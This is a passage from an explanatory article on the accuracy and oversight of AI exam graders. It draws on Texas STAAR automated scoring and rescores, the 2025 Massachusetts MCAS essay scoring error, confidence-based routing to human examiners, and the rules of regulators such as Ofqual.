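| 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 7% |

Even a good grader, whether human or AI, may fail a student who is only one mark above the boundary, so it is fair to compare an AI grader with the examiners it would replace. If an examiner's error is 3 marks, a student three marks above the boundary already has a 16% chance of failing. Switching to an AI grader with an error of 4 marks increases that chance by 7 percentage points.

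For a whole year group, suppose there are 20 students at each mark near the boundary. Adding up their individual chances gives

$$20 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 8\sigma$$

students who fail wrongly, which is 32 with an error of 4 marks and 16 with an error of 2. About as many pass wrongly. Each further grade boundary adds its own wrong results.

Harshness makes this worse for students just above the boundary. If the grader with an error of 4 marks is also 1.5 marks too harsh on average, the student three marks above the boundary fails 35% of the time instead of 23%.

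A school can also start from the risk it will accept. The error must be under 1.8 marks to keep this student's chance of failing below 5%, and under 1.3 marks to keep it below 1%. The acceptable risk depends on the stakes. An error of four marks in a hundred could make a student lose a university place if it happens on a final exam, but on a weekly quiz worth 2% of a course it changes the course result by less than a tenth of a mark.

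The reliability of a total mark also depends on how many parts are marked separately. Independent errors partly cancel when marks are added, but an error that an AI grader repeats on every answer adds up. A school therefore has to measure the error on total marks itself, because it can't work it out from single questions.

A right of appeal makes a larger error tolerable, but only for students who use it. If half of the wrongly failed students appeal and an examiner corrects every case, the 23% risk falls to about 11%. Hardly anyone appeals a mark that is too high, so wrong passes remain. These are serious when the exam qualifies people to wire houses or give injections. Cost also affects who appeals. In Texas, a school district pays $50 for each rescore it requests that doesn't improve the score, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*.

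### Three published thresholds

The best-known standards for automated scoring use agreement statistics instead of boundary errors. Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service set them out in 2012 in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. (This is David Williamson, not the Joanna Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) Texas cites them for its state school tests, known as STAAR, as the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains:

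- The quadratic weighted kappa between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- That kappa should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15 in either direction. This is the mean difference between automated and human scores divided by their standard deviation.

The 0.70 threshold sets a minimum level of agreement. When the two sets of marks have the same average and spread, kappa equals the correlation, and a correlation below 0.70 means that one set explains less than about half the variance in the other ($0.70^2 = 0.49$). The second threshold rules out a grader that reaches 0.70 on a question where two examiners would reach 0.90. The third limits leniency and harshness, which lower kappa only slightly when marks are widely spread.

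A grader can meet all three and still make many wrong decisions at a boundary. On a paper where marks have a standard deviation of 10, a kappa of 0.70 with equal averages and spreads implies an average squared gap of

$$2 \times 10^2 \times (1 - 0.70) = 60$$

or a typical gap of about 7.7 marks. Some of that is the examiner's error, but it is still far more than the 4 marks in the example above. The third threshold would allow the same grader to be 1.5 marks too harsh.

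The second threshold is loose where examiners agree closely. If two examiners reach a kappa of 0.95, an AI grader can drop to 0.85 and still meet the threshold. That drop triples the average squared gap between marks if the spread of marks stays the same.

The abstract by Williamson, Xi and Breyer also describes the thresholds as guidelines for using automated scoring to complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, which is a narrower purpose than replacing examiners.

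Texas has added a requirement from PARCC, a group of American states that developed school tests together. On short answers, the rate at which the automated score matches the final human score can be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than the rate at which two human raters match each other. For essays, Texas adds two raters' scores together, so there is no comparable figure for human agreement, and only the 0.70 and 0.15 thresholds apply to the final scores.

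The Texas software is a scoring engine trained on marked answers to the same question, unlike a general model working from instructions. Its spring 2024 results show how much disagreement these standards allow. In a random sample of answers, its scoring met the state's criteria on all 24 questions, and kappa on the essays was between 0.81 and 0.92. However, when scoring the essays' ideas from 0 to 6, the engine matched the human score exactly on only 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level. It differed by at least two points on 7% to 13%.

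Joanna Williamson argues that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that an AI's marks reflect what the exam is supposed to test. For example, if the AI and human markers agree because both prefer long answers, they could stop agreeing once students learn to write longer ones. The evidence required should also increase with the stakes and with the AI's influence on the final mark, so an AI that marks alone needs much stronger evidence than one that only checks examiners' work.

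### How to run a trial

A school or exam board needs evidence from a trial with its own questions and students. It should decide in advance what result would be good enough, for example that the AI grader wrongly fails no more students than an examiner does. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the trial produces.

Next it should fix the exact model version, instructions, mark scheme and settings. If any of these changes, the results no longer apply without further checks. It should use scripts that played no part in writing or improving the instructions. Extra scripts from near the grade boundaries, where errors do most harm, are helpful as long as they don't distort the overall averages.

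Tests of an AI grader should include the answers on which examiners disagree. In Texas, the data used to retrain the scoring engine during the spring 2024 tests came mostly from answers on which two raters had agreed, which made human agreement look higher than it was. The same selection could make an AI grader look better than it is, because disputed answers tend to be the hard ones.

Two examiners should mark each script independently, without seeing the AI mark or each other's. Their marks make it possible to separate the AI's error from the examiners'. If all the errors are unrelated, then

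$$\sigma_{\text{AI}}^2 = \text{var}(\text{AI} - \text{examiner}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{var}(\text{examiner 1} - \text{examiner 2})$$

Suppose the gaps between the AI's marks and an examiner's have a standard deviation of 5 marks, and the gaps between the two examiners' marks have a standard deviation of 4.2. Each examiner's own error then has a variance of $4.2^2/2$, or about 8.8, which is a standard deviation of about 3 marks. The AI's is $\sqrt{25 - 8.8}$, or about 4 marks. The boundary calculation needs these two standard deviations. If the AI and the examiners share some errors, the formula makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

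The trial can then look for problems that an average would hide:

- **By question.** An AI grader may do well on the paper as a whole but badly on one question. ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* reports that on one Texas third-grade essay worth ten points, about half the students got zero and nobody got nine or ten. The question may simply have been too hard, but an examiner should read a sample of the zeros before anyone accepts that explanation.
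- **By boundary.** For each grade boundary, count the students whom the AI grader and the examiners' average put on different sides, and in which direction.
- **By student group.** A gap between the AI and human marks that differs by first language, dialect or disability needs investigation, though it can't show by itself which marker is biased. Small groups give unreliable answers. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 5 marks, it takes about 90 scripts from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-mark shift.
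- **Across repeated runs.** Grade every script at least three times with nothing changed, and count the students whose grade changes.
- **By whether the model can solve the question.** Have the model attempt each question several times without the mark scheme. Then compare its grading, with the scheme, on the questions it solved and those it failed.

The last comparison needs the examiners' error on the same questions as a control, because hard questions may be harder for anyone to mark. If the AI's error grows on the questions it failed but the examiners' error doesn't, examiners should mark those questions. A strong model may fail only one or two questions on a school paper. That is too few to estimate the effect, but the students' answers to those questions still warrant a closer look.

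A trial also gives the rates at which the AI grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails students. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such rates to correct an overall figure. Let $p$ be the share of students the AI passes, $q_1$ the share of deserving students it passes, and $q_0$ the share of undeserving students it fails. The true pass rate is then

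$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the AI grader passes 90% of the students who deserve to pass but also 30% of the others, and half of a new class passes, the true pass rate is $(0.5 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6$, or only 33%. This correction can show that a class's results are too generous, but not which students should have failed. It also assumes that $q_0$ and $q_1$ (here 0.7 and 0.9) stay the same, and they will change if the new class has more students near the boundary.

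Even a careful trial will miss rare faults. If a fault affects one script in 500, a school would need about 1,500 trial scripts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A scoring error in Massachusetts in 2025 was about that rare.

### The Massachusetts essay error

Massachusetts uses automated scoring to grade essays in its state school tests, known as MCAS. In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent for the district, re-rated three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7 and deserved 6, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

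The state's education department attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue, without explaining it further. The errors affected about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. That is nearly ten essays per district, though the department put the average at one or two students. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and rechecked the scores in randomly selected batches. The department said it had resolved the problem by early August, before families would normally receive full score reports.

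Under the normal distribution used earlier, a grader with a typical error of one point would almost never make such a six-point error. But technical failures don't follow the pattern of ordinary misjudgements, so they can happen even when the average error is low.

Human readers also scored 10% of the essays as a check. If they chose those essays at random, about 140 of the faulty ones should have been among them, yet it was a teacher who reported the problem. The check may have missed it because 140 bad scores would barely have changed the agreement figures for some 75,000 essays. Looking for gaps of four or more points on individual essays would have been more likely to expose the fault than looking only at averages. Having someone read a sample of the essays that scored zero would also help, because a zero on a long, coherent essay is easy to recognise as a mistake.

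The discovery depended on districts seeing preliminary results and having time to question them, and on a teacher who knew the students' writing. Exam boards that mark anonymous scripts and return only a grade would probably have missed it.

Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025) describes more human checking for older students. In grades 3 to 8, human scorers read 10% of essays after the computer has scored them. In grade 10, every essay gets one automated score and one human score. A human would therefore have read the Lowell essay if a tenth-grader had written it.

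Simpler parts of a scoring system can also fail. The Texas Tribune reports that a routine review of very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, raised the scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, or roughly 27,000. The state says its scoring engine hadn't graded any of the answers involved.

### Sending doubtful answers to an examiner

Random checks show how well a grader performs overall, but they are inefficient for finding individual errors. An examiner who checks a random 12% of answers will see only about 12% of the mistakes. Routing is meant to catch more of them by sending examiners the answers the AI grader is most likely to have marked wrongly.

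Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, used disagreement between repeated runs as a sign that a grade might be wrong. Students in an introductory mechanics course explained in words how they had solved three exam problems. GPT-4o, now an old model, graded each explanation five times on three yes-or-no items without a reference answer, and the most common result became the grade. Two people also graded the explanations independently, and Chen and Wan treated the AI's grade as potentially wrong where it differed from both of theirs.

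Their confidence index is based on entropy, a measure of how scattered the five results are. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave result $i$, then on a scale where five different results score 1,

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln 5}$$

Five matching results score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.31, and a three-to-two split scores 0.42. With a threshold of 0.4, only a three-to-two split would go to an examiner. Chen and Wan also used a threshold of 0.4, though their index may be scaled differently. They found that examiners could catch about 40% of the potential errors by reviewing 10% to 15% of the answers.

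That is about three or four times better than choosing answers at random, but it leaves 60% of the errors in place. A model that misreads an answer the same way every time produces an entropy of zero, so the index can't flag the mistake.

Texas instead uses a statistical model, trained on human-scored answers, to predict whether the engine's score will match the human one. Human raters score the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, as well as those with unusual vocabulary or odd combinations of scores. They also score a further random sample of about 10% as a general check. When a human scores an answer, that score is final.

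On the short answers in 2024, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample but only 72.5% on low-confidence answers. The state applied the confidence rule twice, before and after retraining the engine, so it flagged about 18% of the short answers outside the random sample. These figures imply that the flags caught roughly four in ten of the mismatches. GPT-5.5's confidence flags on the Olympiad papers also caught about 40% of the large differences. Three different methods thus missed more than half of the errors they were meant to catch, although what counted as an error differed among them.

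A method of choosing which answers to send to examiners may work on one kind of question but fail on another. Using disagreement between models, for example, failed on physics essays. A school should therefore test this routing as well as the grading, by having examiners mark a random sample of the answers that the system would have accepted.

The answers routed to people are also harder for people to grade. On the low-confidence short answers in Texas, two human raters agreed 78.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% in the random sample. A single examiner's mark is therefore less reliable on the answers that the system relies on people to grade, which is a reason to give disputed answers two examiners when the stakes are high.

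### Examiners who accept the AI's mark

A reviewer who sees the AI's mark first may simply accept it, especially after approving fifty in a row. If routing sends reviewers 40% of the wrong marks and they correct half of those, only 20% of the wrong marks are fixed. A school could easily believe it had human oversight while the other 80% went through unchanged.

In the calculus study at Irvine, reviewers who had seen the AI's marks gave marks closer to them than did the teaching assistants who had marked the quizzes independently. This suggests that the AI's marks influenced the reviewers, but the design couldn't show by how much. In Texas, human raters don't see the engine's score, so they can't copy it. Schools could do the same by revealing the AI's mark only after the examiner has entered one. This takes longer than clicking "accept", but an examiner who accepts a mark instantly is unlikely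 to have checked it properly.

English exam boards could use their seeds, the answers with definitive marks, to measure how readily reviewers accept wrong AI marks. A board would attach a plausible but incorrect AI mark and comment to some seeds, then count how many the reviewers correct. It would have to remove the planted marks before releasing results.

Joanna Williamson warns that it is hard to add human review without losing the time AI marking was supposed to save, and that examiners who mark less may lose expertise. This loss could grow slowly, since each year fewer people would have marked enough scripts to recognise the AI grader's mistakes. In The Austin Chronicle, David DeMatthews, an education policy researcher at the University of Texas, says of monitoring that "people stop checking."

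### Texas after the first rescores

Texas is the best example of automated scoring with real consequences. In spring 2024, the state scored 9.7 million written answers in its reading and language arts tests. The scoring engine alone decided the score for 71.8% of them, and human raters decided the rest, about 2.7 million. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state hired almost 10,000 fewer human scorers than the year before and saved about $9.8 million. According to the state, each engine is trained on 3,000 human-scored essays, and if it stops matching human scores well enough, scoring pauses until staff have retrained it and rescored the affected answers.

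The engine makes some decisions by fixed rules, with no human involved. It gives zero to any essay that has eight words or fewer, or that copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or question. In 2024 these two rules covered 8.6% of essays. The rules may be sensible, but a mistake in one would affect thousands of students in the same way, and low-confidence routing wouldn't catch it.

Districts have challenged many scores. Dallas asked for rescores of more than 5,000 tests in 2025, and human raters raised the scores on about a third of them. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that at one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 tests received higher scores and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of those students no longer had to take a remedial class.

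These results don't mean that a third of all the engine's scores are too low, because districts choose which tests to submit, and the fee gives them a reason to pick those most likely to go up. A second human reading would also raise some scores that a first human had given. For a fair estimate, humans would need to rescore a random sample without seeing the engine's scores. But whatever the engine's overall accuracy, rescoring changed the result for the seven students who passed.

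Since December 2025, Texas has automatically sent language arts essays for rescoring when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The agency's notice, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, describes this as an early start on House Bill 8, a state law that requires automatic rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year.

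Re-marking answers near a boundary is a good idea because wrong decisions cluster there, but the band re-marked should be at least as wide as the AI's typical error. Suppose, as before, that students are evenly spread around the boundary and the typical error is 4 marks, and that the second mark is always right. Examiners who re-mark every fail within one mark of the boundary would catch only 28% of the wrongful fails. A band of four marks would catch 79%, and a band of eight would catch 98%.

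The Texas band looks narrow by that standard. The kappas and standard deviations published for the 2024 essays imply that the engine's total typically differed from the human's by at least about 1.1 points out of ten in grade 9 and 1.4 in grade 10. If a student deserved exactly the score needed for the next level but wrongly lost two points on the essay, the rescoring rule would miss the error. Because the rule rescores only students just below a level, it also leaves undeserved passes uncorrected, as appeals do. A school may reasonably prefer that when a wrong fail harms the student much more than a wrong pass harms anyone else.

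### What regulators allow

England, unlike Texas, doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work. The exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote to all awarding organisations in September 2023 to say that this breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that marking decisions require human judgement, and that the potential for bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. The policy treats computer-based marking differently where human experts have set all the rules and the system can't adapt beyond them.

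Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026 and put more emphasis on innovation, efficiency and growth. Its position on sole marking appears unchanged, since the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

The rule also covers marking by schools and colleges. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* says that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", and that Gateway applies the restriction to all its qualifications, including those that a school or college marks itself. If a teacher accepted every AI mark without reading the work, it would be hard to say that a person had assessed it. How much human involvement is enough remains unsettled, and Joanna Williamson calls this a key regulatory question.

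The European Union's AI Act classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for education uses to 2 December 2027.

Ofqual hasn't ruled out a larger role for AI. In her paper, Joanna Williamson accepts principled arguments for automated marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case for it. The evidence has to be specific to the qualification, its questions and its students. That favours exams with similar questions and candidates each year, because a board can spread the cost of a proper trial over several years.

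In the meantime, Ofqual is encouraging research into AI as a check on examiners, much like the second-marker role that OpRaise considered promising for essays.
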